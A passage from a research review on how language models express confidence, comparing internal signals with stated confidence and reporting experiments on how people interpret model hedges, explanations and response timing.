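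*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites all three studies as evidence that models have a useful internal signal and fail to state it. Miao and Ungar's result fits that reading best. The other two fit less well because Kumaran and colleagues found a stored signal that does reach the output, and Zhao and colleagues found components that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. A model could have both a useful signal and a separate tendency to state high confidence, but no single experiment has measured both in the same model.

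### Asking the model to reconsider

Researchers can also study stated confidence by comparing it with what the model does when it can revise its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

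The model marked 98% of its right answers as right, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had marked as wrong but only 27% of those it had marked as right, so keeping an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.737, while token probabilities did no better than chance, at 0.481. A probe at the line break after the answer reached 0.958. These figures measure how well one judgement by the model predicts another, so they don't show that either judgement is correct. The probe predicted much less well which answers would become right when the model changed them, with an AUROC of 0.614, though stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance.

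In these experiments the verdict depended on the content of the answer. When the researchers showed Gemma false answers it had not written, it detected unrelated ones much more easily than plausible ones. In Zhao and colleagues' control, by contrast, a plausible substitute and an unrelated one had nearly the same effect. The difference in results could be due to model size, since Gemma is about nine times larger than the models in that control, or to Zhao and colleagues' use of a selected set of cases.

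### Does a model have privileged access to its own accuracy?

*Generalized Correctness Models* cites *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) as an example of fine-tuning a model to judge its own answers. If the model uses information available only to itself, it should judge those answers more accurately than a second model trained on the same examples.

*Generalized Correctness Models* ran this comparison on MMLU with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict whether an answer was right, and used the probability it gave the word "yes" as its confidence. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions.

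| Whose answers | Predictor | Sees only the question | Also sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, Qwen had a small advantage in predicting its own results and Llama had none. The predictors' similar accuracy in this condition, which the paper emphasises, is uninformative. Qwen predicted its own results correctly 83.1% of the time, but it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well.

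Without any fine-tuning, the most capable model was usually the best at predicting whether an answer was correct. Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B judged the same answers with an AUROC of 0.822. Records of past performance also helped. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models predicted their correctness better than versions trained on one model each, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. A user may therefore get a better estimate from an outside model that can draw on a good record of past answers than from the model that gave the answer.

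These comparisons can miss private information that makes little difference to the predictions. *Masked by Consensus* distinguishes public features of a question, such as its subject, from private states, such as whether a model has retrieved a fact. Questions that are hard for both models can hide a small contribution from private states.

The tests are evidence against the assumption that a model must be the best authority on its own accuracy. Similarly, a doctor may judge a patient's fever better than the patient can, even though only the patient feels it.

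### From an internal signal to a credence

If future experiments found a model whose stated confidence closely matched an internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and changing that signal changed the stated confidence, the stated confidence would report information about correctness in the same sense that a fuel gauge reports the level in the tank. Users would have a reason to expect it to stay informative on new questions, provided the signal remained accurate there.

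Concluding that the model has a credence requires the further premise that an internal state is a degree of belief if it carries information about correctness and influences the stated number. Someone could accept all the measurements and still reject this premise, since the float in a fuel tank carries information about the fuel level and moves the gauge's needle but has no beliefs. A functionalist would also require the state to respond to evidence and guide choices, which experiments can test.

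One test would be to steer the signal upwards and measure the model's behaviour as well as its stated percentage. If the signal works as a credence, the model should also abstain less often, accept bets at less favourable odds and keep its answer more often when asked to reconsider. If only the percentage changes, the signal controls little beyond how the model talks about its answers. A second test would be to give the model evidence against an answer and check whether the signal falls before the model states a new percentage.

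In the error-detection experiments, Kumaran and colleagues damaged the information about the answer and then restored the activations at the line break, which partly brought back the model's ability to detect errors. The storage experiments had already shown that activations at this position affect stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applied steering to decisions about whether to abstain. These results suggest that related signals affect several kinds of output, but they do not establish that one signal drives them all in the right proportions.

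To be a credence in an answer, the internal state must also be about that answer. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe made its prediction before the model had produced an answer, so the model did not yet have a claim about a film director or a sum to believe to any degree. The signal could at most correspond to a credence that the model would answer correctly, which is different from a credence in the answer it later gives.

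Attributing conviction to a model requires an even stronger premise. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose and still check the result, because they are not wholly convinced. So even an internal value near 1 would not show that a model is psychologically certain. One could propose that a model is convinced when it treats a question as settled, and test whether it does by offering it a chance to look up the answer without penalty. If conviction also involves feeling sure, the argument would need another premise connecting a refusal to look with that feeling.

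## Experiments with people who read the model's confidence statements

A model's confidence statements can be calibrated and still mislead the people who read them. Suppose a model puts "probably" before 100 answers and 70 of them are right. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% will trust the answers too much, and one who takes it to mean 50% will check some answers unnecessarily.

Readers can interpret the same confidence statement differently, so the calibration of their interpretations needs its own test. Researchers can ask people how likely each answer is to be right and compare their estimates with the share that were right, using the same scores as for a model. A percentage leaves less room for interpretation than a word, but readers may still adjust it for the tone, length or speed of the reply.

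### What readers do with "most likely" and "pretty sure"

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases came before it. The task simulated trivia questions and did not use real model outputs. These are some of the results:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
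| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People split almost evenly on whether to rely on an answer marked "pretty sure". They may still have agreed about the probability, since two people could both take the phrase to mean 75% and differ in how sure they need to be before relying on an answer. The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

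The result for "most likely" suggests that a phrase can mislead readers even when the model uses it correctly. If a question has four possible answers with chances of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the first is the most likely but is still probably wrong. If a model described that answer as "most likely", most readers would rely on it, although it has only a 40% chance of being right.

Models also use the phrases that lead readers to reject almost every answer that contains them. *Relying on the Unreliable* counted hedges in the output of chat models and found "I'm not sure" 2,338 times, about three times as often as "I'm not entirely sure". If half the answers with such a hedge were right, readers who ignored them all would lose useful information. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from before 2024 that found models' verbal expressions of confidence poorly calibrated.

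### What explanations leave out

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' estimates of the probability that a model's answer was right with the model's token probabilities. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions. In the two main experiments, 301 native English speakers in the United States each made these estimates for 40 questions. They saw each question with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence figure from the model.

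In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. In the second, the researchers had each model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The last column of the table shows the results for only the cases in which this wording matched the token probability.

| Model | Measure | Token probability | Readers, usual explanation | Readers, matched wording |
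|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the token probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also greatly overestimated the accuracy of the two older models. Their calibration error for GPT-4o mini was nearly as low as the model's, but they were still bad at identifying its wrong answers.

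The way the questions were chosen may explain part of the overestimation. The researchers chose questions that spread the token probabilities over the whole range, so the set had more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the selected questions, so a reader who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM2 was about equally accurate on the full set (51%) and the selection (50%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

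Steyvers and colleagues describe the result as a gap between what models know and what people think they know. In non-mental terms, the token probabilities contained information about correctness that the explanations didn't convey. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. People who rate replies during training may prefer detailed, convincing explanations, or a model that has already written an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it. The experiments did not test either idea.

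### Longer explanations and matched wording

The second experiment also varied the length of the replies. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and the hedge, in about nine words. Readers gave the highest estimates for long explanations and the lowest for the shortest replies. But the extra text didn't help them find the errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, and the difference may be due to chance.

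The wording had a strong effect in the expected direction for all three models. In the longer replies, the instruction to sound unsure could also change the argument. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain briefly why it was not sure of answer A to a physics question, it ended its reply with "The correct answer is [D]." This gave readers a reason to doubt A besides the reply's tone.

The improvement from matched wording comes from a simulation, and no participant saw a full set of explanations matched to the token probabilities. The researchers assigned the wording without regard to the token probability, then discarded the estimates where the two didn't fit. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649. Both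 are still better than with the usual explanations, but by a smaller margin. People who saw consistently informative hedges might learn to use them better, but this design could not show that.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they did not have better answers of their own. A confidence statement is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

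### Speed, difficulty and the label "robot"

People also infer confidence when nobody has stated any. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on these inferences, with 52 to 113 participants in each after exclusions. Participants watched a robot or a "computer algorithm" make simple choices. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* wrongly describes these machines as chatbots.

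In the first experiment, participants watched a series of choices about which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Some choices were supposedly made by another person and some by a robot, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident the chooser seemed. The same procedure generated both sets of choices, including their accuracy and timing.

Participants gave higher ratings to faster choices and to correct ones. They also gave higher ratings on easier images, but only when the choice was right. They still rated the robot higher than the person, with averages of 54 and 46. The machine's average was 4 to 12 points higher across this experiment and three variations: one with faster, more regular timing, one with an algorithm that had no picture, and one with questions about which of two countries had more people. Ratings of the machine and the person did not differ overall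 in a task about recognising emotions from faces.

The label also affected decisions in another experiment, where people could revise their own choice after receiving advice. They switched more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, although the human and algorithmic advisers were equally accurate.

Colombatto and Fleming call this an "illusion of confidence". The finding comes from comparing ratings of the same behaviour under two labels, so it doesn't depend on whether the robot has any confidence.

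A final experiment tested where the higher ratings come from. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then rated the confidence of both in a second stage, when each was right about 65% of the time. The algorithm with the better earlier record got an average rating of 59, and the other got 55. Relying on a past record is reasonable, and the participants weren't told that the records no longer applied. A reader who assumes that a new model is as accurate as an older one could make the same mistake.

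Whether speed is a good cue depends on what causes it. The robot in the first experiment had response times based on those of real people, for whom speed can reflect how easy a choice was. A chatbot's delay may depend on the length of its reply or the load on the provider's servers, and both are weak guides to whether the answer is right.

Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov at New York University varied how long a chatbot took to answer. Washington Square News (2026) reports that their 240 participants rated slower replies as more useful and intelligent, although the output was identical. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, waits of 9 or 20 seconds led to better ratings than a wait of 2 seconds, and users interpreted the pause as thinking. Participants rated quality rather than confidence, so these results don't contradict the finding that quick choices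 seem confident. A quick reply could seem both sure and careless. A delay unrelated to the evidence can therefore change how people judge an answer.

### "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues directly tested whether wording that suggests an inner state affects readers. "I'm not sure, but it seems" is phrased as a report about the speaker, while "It's not clear, but it seems" is phrased as a claim about the evidence.

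The 404 US participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional search engine, based on real replies that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Half of the engine's answers were wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges on half of the replies, and one saw impersonal hedges on half. The replies otherwise gave all three groups the same information.

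| Result | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the engine's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the engine's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the engine (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the engine and willingness to use it, and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these. Showing that first-person wording works better requires comparing the two kinds of hedge directly, and in that comparison the only significant difference was in willingness to use the engine. The study is therefore good evidence that first-person hedges make people more cautious, but weak evidence that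 they do so more than impersonal ones.

Comparing hedged and unhedged replies within each group complicates the picture further. Agreement was 14 points lower for replies with an impersonal hedge and only 6 points lower for replies with a first-person hedge, and only the first of these differences was significant. An exploratory analysis shows the effect on accuracy separately for right and wrong replies:

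| Wording | Engine right: no hedge | Engine right: hedge | Engine wrong: no hedge | Engine wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also led some to reject right ones. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. Caution still helped on balance, because the engine was right only half the time and people working without the engine were right much more often. Hedges on a mostly accurate system need to appear where the errors are. If these effects stayed the same for an engine that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 2 percentage points with first-person wording and 9 with impersonal wording.

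Participants also said what they thought the hedges meant. In the first-person group, 21% attributed them to limitations of the system, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. Another 41% of the first-person group attributed them to conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 52% of the impersonal group. The second difference could easily be chance in groups of this size, but the first probably isn't. Some readers therefore seem to infer from the grammar whether the problem lies in the speaker or in the evidence. A few participants saw the hedge as a way for the system to avoid responsibility, which is close to the view that "probably" limits a speaker's commitment.

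### Choosing the wording

Microsoft's guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites Kim and colleagues and recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…" to set expectations about how well a system works. It warns that these hedges can backfire and need testing with the system's actual users.

The guideline's stated aim is to match the precision of the language to the system's performance. This standard is objective honesty rather than faithfulness to an internal state, although the guideline's examples sound like reports of one. The experiment Microsoft cites did not test hedges with numbers, so it does not directly support the wording "I am 60% confident".

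A better argument for first-person wording than its effect on caution is that "I'm not sure" allows that someone else may be sure, whereas "It's not clear" suggests, perhaps falsely, that the matter is unsettled. The researchers had confirmed an answer to every medical question in their experiment, so an impersonal hedge could wrongly suggest that no answer was known. A patient who believed that might stop looking, but one who took the hedge as a limitation of the search engine could ask a doctor.

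The main argument against first-person wording is that it describes a state the model may not have. It might also make the model seem more humanlike. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this in participants' ratings of the engine, though eight questions may be too few for such an impression to form. Kim and colleagues are more concerned about positive statements such as "I'm certain", which may strengthen misplaced trust if first-person wording strengthens warnings. They suggest that developers may want to avoid such statements.

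Impersonal wording is preferable when the evidence is divided, for example when two good sources give different dates for the opening of a railway. The reply can then describe the disagreement, which a reader can check. When the limitation is the system's, a reply could include the sentence "This search found no reliable source" or state how often similar answers are right. Another experiment of the same design could test whether people respond to such statements as cautiously as they do to "I'm not sure".
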